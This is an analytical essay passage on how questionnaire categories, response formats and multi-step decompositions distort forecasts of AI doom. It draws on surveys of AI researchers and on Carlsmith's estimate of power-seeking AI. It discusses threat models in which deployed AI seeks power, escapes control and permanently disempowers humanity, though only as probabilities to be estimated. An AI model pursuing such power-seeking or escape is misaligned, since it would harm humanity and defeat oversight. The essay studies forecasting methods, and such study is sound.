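| Doom and two others | 1/3 | 10% + 3.5% = 13.5% |
| Doom and five others | 1/6 | 5% + 3.5% = 8.5% |
| Three kinds of doom and three others | 3/6 | 15% + 3.5% = 18.5% in total |

The forecaster believes the same thing in every row, but the largest answer is more than twice the smallest. Each row adds up to 100% once we include the other categories, so nobody could detect the problem from one completed questionnaire.

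A list of categories can also pull down the estimate of a forecaster who is already very worried. With a considered belief of 60% and the same a, the forecaster would give 57% if there are two categories and 47% if doom is one of six. A list can therefore make forecasters look closer to agreement than they are, because it pulls all their answers toward the same number.

Is 0.3 a reasonable value for a? The experiments allow a rough estimate. If two groups have the same considered belief but see different lists, subtracting one stated probability from the other cancels the belief, leaving

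a = (difference in stated probabilities) / (difference in equal shares).

For the decision analysts, the stated probabilities differed by 27% − 12% = 15 points and the equal shares by 80% − 20% = 60 points, so a is about 15/60 = 0.25. Their considered belief is then roughly 9%. Because this estimate compares medians from two different groups of people, it is only weak evidence that 0.3 isn't an exaggeration.

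The model fails in at least two cases. It predicts that someone who puts doom at 0.1% would answer 15% when offered two categories, but many such people would write zero. Presumably a shrinks as people become more certain. The model also doesn't fit the fault tree results. With four branches left, an equal share for "all other problems" was 25%, and averaging that with a considered belief near 47% would give at least 25%. People answered 14%, so they must also have neglected the missing causes.

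### Why there is no neutral list

A pull toward equal probabilities for every category might do little harm if one way of dividing up the future were the correct one. Under the old principle of indifference (also called the principle of insufficient reason), which works well for dice, you should give each of n possibilities a probability of 1/n if you have no reason to think any of them likelier than another.

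The principle of indifference works badly when there is more than one way to count the possibilities. John Maynard Keynes, who gave the principle its modern name in 1921, imagined a book whose colour we know nothing about. It is either red or not red, so the principle gives red a probability of 50%. The same reasoning gives black 50% and blue 50%, and the three add up to 150%.

We could divide the colours more evenly, since "not red" covers more of them than "red", but in other cases no division is obviously even. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example is a factory that produces cubes of unknown size, where equal probabilities for equal ranges of length contradict equal probabilities for equal ranges of volume. The same problem arises with AI. Suppose we know only that going from AI that matches humans to AI that far exceeds them will take between one and ten years. If equal ranges of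 time are equally likely, the chance that it takes less than two years is 1/9, or 11%. But we could instead measure speed, the fraction of the transition completed per year, which lies between 1/10 and 1. Taking less than two years means a speed above 1/2, and if equal ranges of speed are equally likely, the chance is 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. Both measures are natural, and we know nothing that favours one over the other.

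Defenders of the principle have an answer for some of these puzzles. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked for the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it, and got 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4 depending on how he picked the chord. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in 1973 that the answer must be 1/2 if it can't depend on the circle's position or size. So symmetry can sometimes determine the right division, as it does for a die, whose faces are alike.

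Doom, bloom and stagnation have no symmetry of this kind. If we treat the categories as equally likely, doom gets 1/3 on that list, 1/2 if the only alternative is "no doom", and 1/5 if it is Paperclipalypse, one of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds. To know that a set of categories really is equally likely, we would already need the probabilities. Even the question "what is your p(doom)?" suggests two categories and pulls people toward 50%.

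*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* describes two studies in which untrained people gave lower and upper probabilities instead of a single number, and these also depended on the categories. A range could in principle avoid this problem, because someone who knows nothing can answer "between 0% and 100%" whatever the categories are, but people don't seem to do that.

### Bias or information?

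People who let the list influence their probabilities are not necessarily making a mistake, because whoever wrote it may know something about the subject. If a researcher who has spent years on AI risk offers five outcomes and one of them is human extinction, a respondent who has never thought about the subject can reasonably infer that extinction is a serious possibility, and raise their probability. Ranges can be informative too. A member of the Decision Analysis Society who was unsure of its present size might have assumed that the ranges were centred on a sensible guess, and one group saw much higher ranges than the other.

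Another experiment by Fox and Clemen, which Fox, Bardolet and Lieb also describe, makes this reading hard to defend. MBA students, who had already learned some probability theory, judged where two stock indices would close at the end of the year. One set of ranges divided the values up to 4,000 into three, and the other combined them into one. The students themselves wrote "NASDAQ" over one set and "JSX" (the Jakarta Stock Index) over the other, depending on whether the last digit of their phone number was odd or even, so they could see that nobody had chosen the ranges to suit the index.

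| Index | 4,000 or below as one range of four | 4,000 or below as three ranges of four |
|---|---|---|
| Jakarta | 25% | 75% |
| NASDAQ | 25% | 50% |

The digits of a phone number carry no information about share prices, but they moved the median probability by 25 points for an index the students knew and by 50 points for one they didn't. The students' inferences about what the researchers knew can't explain that. Confusion about what the categories meant can't explain it either, because "4,000 or below" has only one meaning. Such confusion is a possible explanation in the fault-tree study, where someone might be unsure whether a fault belongs to the starting system or the ignition.

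The same thing happens when people hand out money. In an experiment by Fox, Ratner and Lieb, people divided a financial aid budget among students from different income brackets. The instructions said that the brackets were arbitrary and that people should feel free to give any bracket 0% or 100%. Families with incomes up to $75,000 received an average of 96% of the money when five of the six brackets covered them, and 48% when only one did. *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* found the effect again at a liberal arts college where many of the participants were receiving aid themselves. These results show that a warning isn't enough to stop people from spreading money evenly across categories, although dividing money is different from giving probabilities, and a wish to be fair to each bracket might play a part.

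Outside the laboratory, the categories may still change people's answers partly by giving them information. Experimenters take care to make their categories uninformative, but people who write questionnaires about AI choose theirs for reasons. Respondents who had never considered a gradual loss of human control may learn something by seeing it on a list, and for them a higher p(doom) might be an improvement. But a reader can't tell from the answers how much of the change comes from learning and how much from the pull toward giving each of n categories a probability of 1/n. Learning should last. Someone who has learned that gradual disempowerment is a serious risk should still give doom a higher probability when the next questionnaire offers only "doom" and "no doom", whereas someone who was only pulled toward 1/n will change their answer again.

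### Knowledge, training and money

The stock index experiment also suggests that the effect gets weaker when people know more about what they are forecasting. The students' median rating of their own knowledge was 0 out of 10 for the Jakarta index and 7 for the NASDAQ. In the mixing model, a was 1 for Jakarta, which means that the median student gave every category an equal share, and about 0.5 for the NASDAQ. The students all had the same training in probability, so training doesn't explain the difference.

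Learning from experience also reduces the bias. In a study by See, Fox and Rottenstreich, people watched coloured shapes flash on a screen and then estimated how often each kind had appeared. Their estimates leaned toward 1/4 when they judged the four shapes and toward 1/2 when they judged the two colours. People who had seen more repetitions, at a slower pace, leaned less, though the bias did not disappear. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found a similar effect in how people divided up money and choices, and it was also weaker among those with more relevant experience.

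Splitting an outcome into narrower categories can raise its total probability even in prediction markets, where people trade tickets that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability. Other traders can profit by correcting the difference, as in the example of the bloom tickets, but it persisted in a laboratory experiment by Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), reported in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*. In the experiment, 192 people traded on financial, sporting and weather events. For the temperature in Münster, one group had separate tickets for 20 to 23.9°C and for 24°C or more, and the final prices implied probabilities of 35.4% and 49.6%, or 85% together. A second group had one ticket for everything above 20°C and priced it at 70.7%. According to The Journalist's Resource's summary of the same title, the average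 gap was 15 percentage points for weather, 23 for sports and 27 for finance.

The two groups traded separately, so nobody could buy the broad ticket in one market and sell the narrow ones in the other. Traders who can do that should close most of the gap. But separate markets are a fair model of a survey, where each respondent usually sees only one version of the list.

The researchers also ran a game lasting several weeks in which 456 players bet on basketball and football results. For example, one group could bet on the Miami Heat winning 4 to 7 playoff games or 8 to 11, while another had a single range of 4 to 11. The players' own probabilities for the narrow ranges added up to more than those for the broad range covering the same results, by a median of 20 percentage points in basketball and 15 in football.

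Evidence from real markets also supports this effect, but less directly, because nobody assigned the categories at random. Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* describes 153 markets, run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, in which professionals traded on economic statistics. Prices predicted the statistics reasonably well but were biased toward equal probabilities. The team also studied 6.3 million starts by racehorses between 1992 and 2001. Bettors overrated long shots most in races with few horses, as they would if they gave some weight to a 1/n chance for each horse. Other theories could explain any one of these findings, but Sonnemann and colleagues argue that none explains all four.

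The conditions that weaken this effect are mostly missing from forecasts of doom. Nobody can watch a thousand civilizations build advanced AI and count how many survive, and traders can't collect on a bet that humanity will die out. AI researchers' knowledge of AI should help them more than training in probability would, but only if it helps them judge how likely each category is relative to the others. An engineer who can explain exactly how a language model learns may have very little idea whether permanent stagnation is twice or ten times as likely as permanent disempowerment, and may not be much better at judging that than the students were at judging the Jakarta index.

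## Do surveys about AI show these effects?

Answers to surveys about AI depend on how researchers ask the question, but it is harder to show that the outcome categories cause the differences. To isolate partition dependence, researchers would have to divide one set of AI outcomes in two different ways and randomly assign each respondent to one version. The best-known surveys either changed other things as well or never changed the categories.

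### Three questions about extinction

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, the largest of AI researchers up to then. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited, had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Nearly all respondents answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction.

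| What AI might cause: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | People | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Through human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Through future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Extinction from losing control of AI is only one form of extinction from AI advances, yet it got a higher median and mean, as it had in 2022. Respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so the difference comes from either the wording or chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the gap it would typically produce between groups this large.

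The doubling of the median overstates the difference in answers. People answer this sort of question in round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%. If 47% of people give at least 10%, the median is 5%, but if 51% do, the median is 10%.

Support theory offers a natural explanation. The phrase "inability to control" specifies how the disaster would happen, and a disaster can feel more likely when its cause is described. The random assignment isolates this effect of description fairly well. The effect isn't partition dependence, because each respondent gave one probability for one event and saw no list of outcomes.

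### Five outcomes that add up to 100%

The same researchers also answered a question that listed the possible outcomes. Grace's team asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers then divided 100% among five long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. The question's example of "extremely bad" was human extinction.

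The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. The mean on the first extinction question was higher, at 16.2%. This is odd, because "extremely bad" seems to cover everything in the extinction question and more, and respondents were told to assume that very capable AI arrives. Both should raise the estimate for "extremely bad".

Partition dependence predicts the drop. "Extremely bad" is one of five categories, so its equal share is 20%, while a question about a single event suggests two categories and an equal share of 50%. Taking the means at face value and putting them into the mixing model gives a weight on equal shares of

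a = (16.2% − 9%) / (50% − 20%) = 0.24,

almost the same as the 0.25 for the decision analysts.

The median answer was 5% on both questions, so the same calculation using medians gives a = 0. In the model, a person's stated probability can never be lower than a times the equal share, so someone who answers 5% when the equal share is 50% can have an a of at most 0.1. Any pull toward equal shares must therefore be weak for the typical researcher, and the gap between the means comes from a minority who gave high answers on the extinction question.

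That gap is consistent with partition dependence, but it could also have other causes. The extinction question came at the end of the survey for everyone, after a series of questions about AI's future, and it mentioned disempowerment, which the five-way question did not. Making five numbers add up to 100% may also lead people to think harder about the good outcomes.

The categories don't determine the answers. In the journal version of their paper (October 2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe a 2019 survey that used the same five outcomes. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%, a tenth of the 20% each outcome would get in an equal split. In their own surveys, the mean for that outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, although the list had not changed. That five-point drop is not much smaller than the gap we are trying to explain.

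It is also unclear what respondents had in mind when they chose "extremely bad". Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the results don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster, and Grace suspects that the share for extinction is low. Headlines that report these answers as a "risk of extinction" may therefore overstate how likely the surveyed researchers think extinction is.

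These results describe opinion in 2023, and AI has moved quickly since. The researchers' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with AI in November 2026, three years after the survey. Grace ran another round of the survey in 2024 and described the results in October 2025 as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a different survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. We can't convert that view about policy into a probability of doom.

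### All tasks, or all occupations

The largest discrepancy in the 2023 survey concerns dates. Grace's team asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every occupation. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption. An occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task.

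| Survey | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations was never less than 69 years. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. The people asked about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest jobs to automate may well have led them to give later dates. The people asked about tasks didn't answer those questions first, and they were instructed to assume that science continues without major disruption. The word "occupations" may also have made people think of physical work, or of whether employers would actually use the machines.

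Picturing the hardest case resembles unpacking, but the two questions differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much it affected the answers. Partition dependence is an unlikely explanation, because neither question asked people to divide probability among categories of work.

The gap still matters for p(doom). To estimate the chance of doom by 2100, a forecaster might take the chance that AI surpasses humans by then and multiply it by the chance of doom if it does. The "tasks" answers imply that AI will surpass humans well before 2100, while the "occupations" answers make this less likely than not. The same researchers' opinions could therefore support quite different estimates of p(doom).

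A randomised comparison in the survey gives cleaner evidence. Half of the respondents gave the probability that a milestone would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that can do every task, the probability reached 50% after 34 years in the first group's answers and after 17 years in the second's.

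Partition dependence can't explain why the first group's even-chance date was as late as 34 years. The 10, 20 and 50-year marks divide the future into four periods, and giving each an equal 25% would put the even-chance date at 20 years. A pull toward equal probabilities would therefore have brought the first group's answers closer to the second group's 17 years.

### Dangers on and off the list

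Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people neglect causes missing from a fault tree. People may do the same with lists of AI dangers. Grace's team gave 1,345 researchers eleven worrying scenarios, such as misinformation, worsening inequality and engineered viruses, and asked how much concern each deserved. They could also add a scenario of their own. Only 115 did, but three quarters of those considered their addition a substantial or extreme concern. The rest may have added nothing because the list covered almost everything, because they didn't think of what was missing, or because writing in an answer takes effort. We can't tell which without a second group that saw a shorter list.

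Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has a more basic objection to the questions themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he was invited to take part in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. On this view, asking people about extinction already suggests that it is a real possibility.

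Another survey of AI researchers gives this some support. When asked to name, in their own words, the one thing about AI that worried them most, only 3% mentioned existential risks. But this is consistent with the 5% median, because a person can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

AI Impacts answers a related charge, that people already worried about extinction were more willing to take part. The invitation didn't mention risk, about 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page, and researchers who had given the subject little or no thought had the same 5% median as everyone else. This is a convincing reply to the charge of a skewed sample, but the matching median doesn't help much against Dietterich's objection, because people who have barely thought about a subject are the most likely to take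 a cue from the question. Researchers who had thought about it a lot provide better evidence against him, since they gave similar or slightly higher numbers and a passing cue should have affected them less.

Adding an example doesn't always change answers. Everyone who was asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research saw four examples of it in a description, and a random half also saw a fifth, about bias in AI models. The fifth example made no detectable difference to the answers. But that question was about priorities, and the tendency toward equal shares may be stronger for probabilities.

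A 2021 survey by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett comes closer to dividing AI catastrophe itself into categories. They asked researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to have been the cause. The scenarios included a takeover by superintelligent AI, a war that AI had made worse, and deliberate misuse. Respondents spread the risk across the scenarios and disagreed considerably about which was most likely.

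A pull toward equal shares could produce an even spread, but so could real uncertainty, or averaging people who each favour a different scenario. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett used only one list of scenarios, so their survey is consistent with partition dependence but can't test it. For the same reason, the averages may not show whether war deserves as much attention as takeover.

### Percentages and odds

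The most extreme effect comes from an experiment the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023. It asked college graduates from the general public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, not just AI. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is about 750,000 times smaller.

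Partition dependence can't explain this, because both versions had the same two possible outcomes (extinction or no extinction) and therefore the same equal share, 50%. The response format did change. A box for percentages encourages whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero, 1%, is 1 in 100. The "1 in X" format makes much smaller chances easy to write down. The examples also gave people something to compare with, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

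The smaller number may not be the real belief, even though people gave it after more help, because the examples may have misled them. Lightning deaths are a steady, well-measured risk, and someone who reads about them may start treating extinction as the same sort of risk. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in 15 thousand and 1 in 15 million. The safest conclusion is that most of these people had no settled credence for either format to measure.

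AI Impacts argues that the result probably doesn't undermine the surveys of experts. A researcher whose real estimate was 0.0001% and who felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would write 5%. Many researchers also gave 10%, 20% or more, and these answers can't all stand for tiny estimates. An employee of the institute, commenting under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among experts, who mostly had views already, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. These guesses are reasonable, but the experiment didn't test experts or superforecasters.

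### Seven answers to choose from

A response format can also include categories. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard about the danger of superintelligent AI. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report the views of 89 audience members before and after the talk. They adapted the first extinction question from the 2023 survey and offered seven answers: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%.

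Before the talk, the median answer was 40–60%. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean of 16.2%.

The answer ranges could account for some of this. People often assume that the middle of a scale is a normal answer, and here the middle was "roughly a coin flip". If the audience had picked ranges at random, the expected mean would have been 50%, with 57% of people putting the risk at 40% or higher. The actual figures were 50.5% and 57%.

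They weren't picking at random, however. After the event, 61% gave the same answer as before, while random choice would have produced a match only one time in seven. Some may have remembered what they chose an hour earlier, but more likely most had an opinion and kept it. People who spend an evening at a talk with that title probably worry more than the average AI researcher.

Kestin and Soares also changed the question by telling people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out many ways disaster might be avoided. Nobody in the audience saw different ranges or a version without this assumption. The categories may have influenced the result, but several other explanations fit it just as well. Each person chose one category of answer, whereas people in the classic experiments divided probability among categories of outcomes.

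The before-and-after comparison is more reliable because the question and the ranges stayed the same. The mean rose by only six points, while the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, whose midpoint is 20 points higher. Ranges this wide exaggerate some changes and hide others. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people who had just listened to the case for doom may have felt some pressure to agree with it.

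### LEAP's three speeds

Scenarios are also categories, and a dispute in late 2025 showed how much depends on where the lowest scenario begins. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports results from LEAP, a panel that includes computer scientists, economists, policy experts and AI company staff. One question described three scenarios for the level AI might reach by the end of 2030, defined by what AI could do cheaply and reliably, whether or not people used it.

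In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, write a decent short story, plan a family holiday and produce a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, but more slowly than most people. Cars still can't drive themselves everywhere, and AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways, so scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from humans. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, beats any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer on its own. The moderate scenario lies between the two.

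Critics said that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress. One pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website whose users have a reputation for expecting fast progress, didn't expect household robots of this kind until 2032. Someone who thought that AI would barely improve after 2025 had no option that fitted, because the list didn't include "none of these".

A co-author of the report replied that panelists were choosing the scenario that best matched reality, so anyone expecting less than "slow" could still choose it. Adding scenarios would have made a long survey longer and the answers more careless. Other LEAP questions covered a wider range. Panelists also disagreed about the starting point, and some thought the slow scenario had already happened.

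The reply answers the logical complaint, because "best match" makes the three scenarios cover every possible future, with "slow" as the catch-all for everything below it. It doesn't answer the psychological complaint that a panelist with a weak opinion may drift toward giving each category a third, when two of the three describe more progress than "slow". If LEAP had split "slow" into "little change from 2025" and the scenario as described, the equal share for rapid progress would have fallen from a third to a quarter. With a weight of 0.25 on equal shares, the stated figure for rapid progress would have fallen by about two percentage points, and the total for the two slow categories would have risen by about four. The critics' objection is therefore sound, but the distortion may have been fairly small. LEAP didn't run the second version, so the actual effect is unknown.

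### Vote shares that became probabilities

The same question drew a more serious criticism because LEAP had asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid and 28% slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute then announced that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

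A predicted vote share can differ greatly from a probability. Suppose an expert is certain that 2030 will be a muddle in which 23% of panelists choose rapid. The correct answer is 23%, although the expert gives no chance at all to a world that most panelists would call rapid. Another expert might see a 23% chance of a transformation so obvious that everyone chooses rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. That expert's average prediction is also 23%. In general,

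expected vote share = sum over possible futures of P(future) × share choosing the scenario in that future.

This equals the probability of the scenario if the panel will be unanimous whatever happens, but not in general.

It is unclear whether panelists gave an average. Suppose a panelist saw a 51% chance that everyone would vote for "rapid" and a 49% chance that no one would. That panelist could answer 51%, which is the average, or 100%, which is the most likely result.

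The author who replied to the critics at first defended the method, arguing that asking people to predict a group's later judgement is an established way to score questions with no objective answer, and that it lets the institute reward accuracy. The institute still changed its wording, and by early December 2025 both the report and the announcement said that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction matters to anyone who wants to use these figures as scenario weights, because the law of total probability requires the probability of each scenario.

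### How the slow scenario has aged

The critics in 2025 thought the "slow" scenario required too much progress from AI, but by late 2026 AI had already exceeded parts of it. AI models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Kestin and Soares noted in March 2026 that AI had made new contributions to theoretical physics, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. A 2030 in which AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems is no longer possible, unless people somehow lose the technology.

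LEAP's experts also underestimated AI's progress in programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one batch of those problems soon after the survey closed.

The slow scenario also describes robots and cars, and progress in mathematics is little guide to how well a machine can load a dishwasher. By 2030, AI might match the rapid scenario in science and the slow scenario in household robotics. Panelists would then have to decide how much each ability counts, and two people who agreed on every fact could vote differently.

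This changes what the categories mean, but not their names. In 2025 a panelist could choose "slow" because they doubted that AI would ever do original science. In late 2026 they can choose it only as the closest match overall, perhaps because its description of robots fits. If LEAP's predicted share for "slow" changes between surveys, part of the reason may be that people read the category differently. And a panelist who starts from equal shares will still give "slow" a third at first, even though much of what it described has been ruled out.

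### A test that would settle it

None of these studies divided the same AI outcomes in different ways for randomly chosen groups of respondents. LEAP reports that tests of framing effects are under way within its panel, which could fill this gap.

The five-way question would be easy to adapt to test for the effect of categories. Half of the respondents would see the original list. The other half would see "extremely bad" in the same words, alongside two broader categories, one for good outcomes and one for everything in between. An equal split among the categories would then give "extremely bad" 33% instead of 20%. If AI researchers give equal shares a weight of 0.25, the mean for "extremely bad" should rise by about 3.3 points. With 1,300 people in each group, and answers as varied as those to the extinction questions, the two means would typically differ by about 0.9 points by chance, so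 the effect should be easy to detect. If the weight is only 0.1, as the medians suggest, the rise would be about 1.3 points, and even a survey of that size could miss it.

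## Does building the number from steps or stories make it more reliable?

A forecaster who finds p(doom) too big a question to answer directly can break it into smaller ones and calculate the result. One way is to list the steps that lead to catastrophe and multiply their probabilities. Another is to list the ways humanity could survive and multiply the chances that each one fails. The multiplication is sound in both cases, but missing items and misjudged probabilities can make the result less accurate than a direct guess.

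### Six steps to catastrophe

The best-known list of steps is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He estimated the chance that by 2070 advanced AI systems seek power against our wishes and cause an existential catastrophe. By advanced, he meant systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or political strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power over people would help those plans succeed.

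Superforecasters later judged the same steps. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that employed Carlsmith, paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for the review. The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned each other's views and revised their answers until May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their final medians with the original numbers.

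| Step, assuming that the earlier ones happen | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
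| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product of the steps** | 5% | 0.2% |
| **Overall estimate** | 5% | 1% |

The percentages are conditional, so Carlsmith's 65% for the fourth step applies only if the first three have happened. His overall probability that such systems do a trillion dollars of damage is 65% × 80% × 40% × 65%, or about 14%.

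Carlsmith treats 5% as a lower bound, because AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the six steps don't happen. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases like this. The estimate also leaves out disasters in which people misuse AI that does what they want.

Splitting the question into six parts did not give Carlsmith a stable number. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, without publishing new numbers for the steps. Raising the first five steps to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% is enough to double the original total, and no step moves by more than 12 points. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even the central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on Carlsmith's mood and which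 considerations came to mind.

Splitting the forecast into steps did show where people disagree. The superforecasters' total was lower than Carlsmith's, at 1% compared with 5%, even though they were more worried about the first three steps, which multiply to 42% in their case and 21% in his. They were much less worried about the last three steps, where their medians multiply to 0.5%, compared with Carlsmith's combined chance of about 25%. They thought humanity was quite likely to be tempted to deploy dangerous AI, but very likely to recover if it did.

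Carlsmith points out that part of the gap is about ethics, because the last step depends on how bad permanent disempowerment would be. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% on that step with his 95% would raise their product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

### Comparing the product with a direct estimate

The superforecasters' median overall estimate of 1% is about five times the product of their median estimates for the steps. The product of medians can differ from the median of each forecaster's own product, so this gap alone doesn't show that multiplying steps lowers the answer.

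| | First step | Second step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Forecaster 2 | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Forecaster 3 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

All three forecasters multiplied correctly, yet the median of their products is 9%, while the product of their median estimates for each step is 1%. Something similar could explain the superforecasters' gap.

A fair test compares the product of each person's step probabilities with the same person's direct estimate. The survey included a question about whether the superforecasters' two figures differed, and in which direction, but Carlsmith's summary doesn't include their answers. One earlier reviewer of his work, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, gave step probabilities that multiply to about 44% but an overall estimate of 65%. Kokotajlo had raised the worry that long chains of steps push estimates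 down. Other reviewers' overall estimates were close to their products, perhaps because they got them by multiplying.

The superforecasters also answered a shorter chain of questions. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans across the board, would arrive by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%. This is higher than 1%, but it allows 130 more years for the catastrophe, so the two answers don't conflict.

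### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016 Yudkowsky gave the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to listing many stages on the way to an outcome, multiplying their probabilities and concluding that the outcome is very unlikely. His example was an August 2015 forecast by the election analyst Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each one a 50% chance, and put Trump's overall chance at 2%.

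By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. On Silver's numbers, the chance of passing the other two was 50% × 50% = 25%. Prediction markets put it at about 75%.

Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. People don't update enough when they imagine the earlier stages going well. If Trump had won months of primaries, Silver's picture of the race must have been wrong in some way, so he should have given Trump better odds in the later stages too. People also avoid probabilities near 0% and 100%, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely. And they overlook other routes to the same outcome that skip some of the "required" stages.

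One surprising election is weak evidence for a general fallacy. The wiki article *Multiple Stage Fallacy* allows that Silver's 2% may have been a reasonable forecast in August 2015. The stronger complaint is about the 25%, which assumed that Trump kept winning. But the markets had seen seven months of polls and debates as well as the results of the first four stages.

Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Kaufman replied that all its probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, and he wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. In a discussion of the post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters there multiplied steps all the time. This is only an anecdote, but the tournament did score people's forecasts.

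In a long chain of steps, avoiding extreme probabilities makes the estimated risk too low when the steps are likely, but can make it too high when they are unlikely. In the mixing model, with a weight of 0.25 on equal shares, someone whose considered belief in a yes-or-no step is 90% will state 80%. Over six such steps, the product falls from 53% to 26%. Someone whose considered belief is 10% will state 20%, which raises the product of two such steps from 1% to 4%. Carlsmith gave two of his six steps less than 50%, and the superforecasters gave three of theirs less than 50%, so avoiding extremes may have raised some of their numbers.

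Multiplying a chain of steps can also make survival look too unlikely. In *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an imaginary conversation, a pessimist argues that two dozen things will change once AI is too powerful to correct, and that people won't handle all of them on the first try. The other character replies that this is the multiple-stage fallacy again. If each of the 24 problems has an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance that all go well is only 29%. To get 90%, we would have to give each one 99.6%, which sounds far too confident. But the problems may not be independent, because an engineer who solves one may have understood something that solves the rest.

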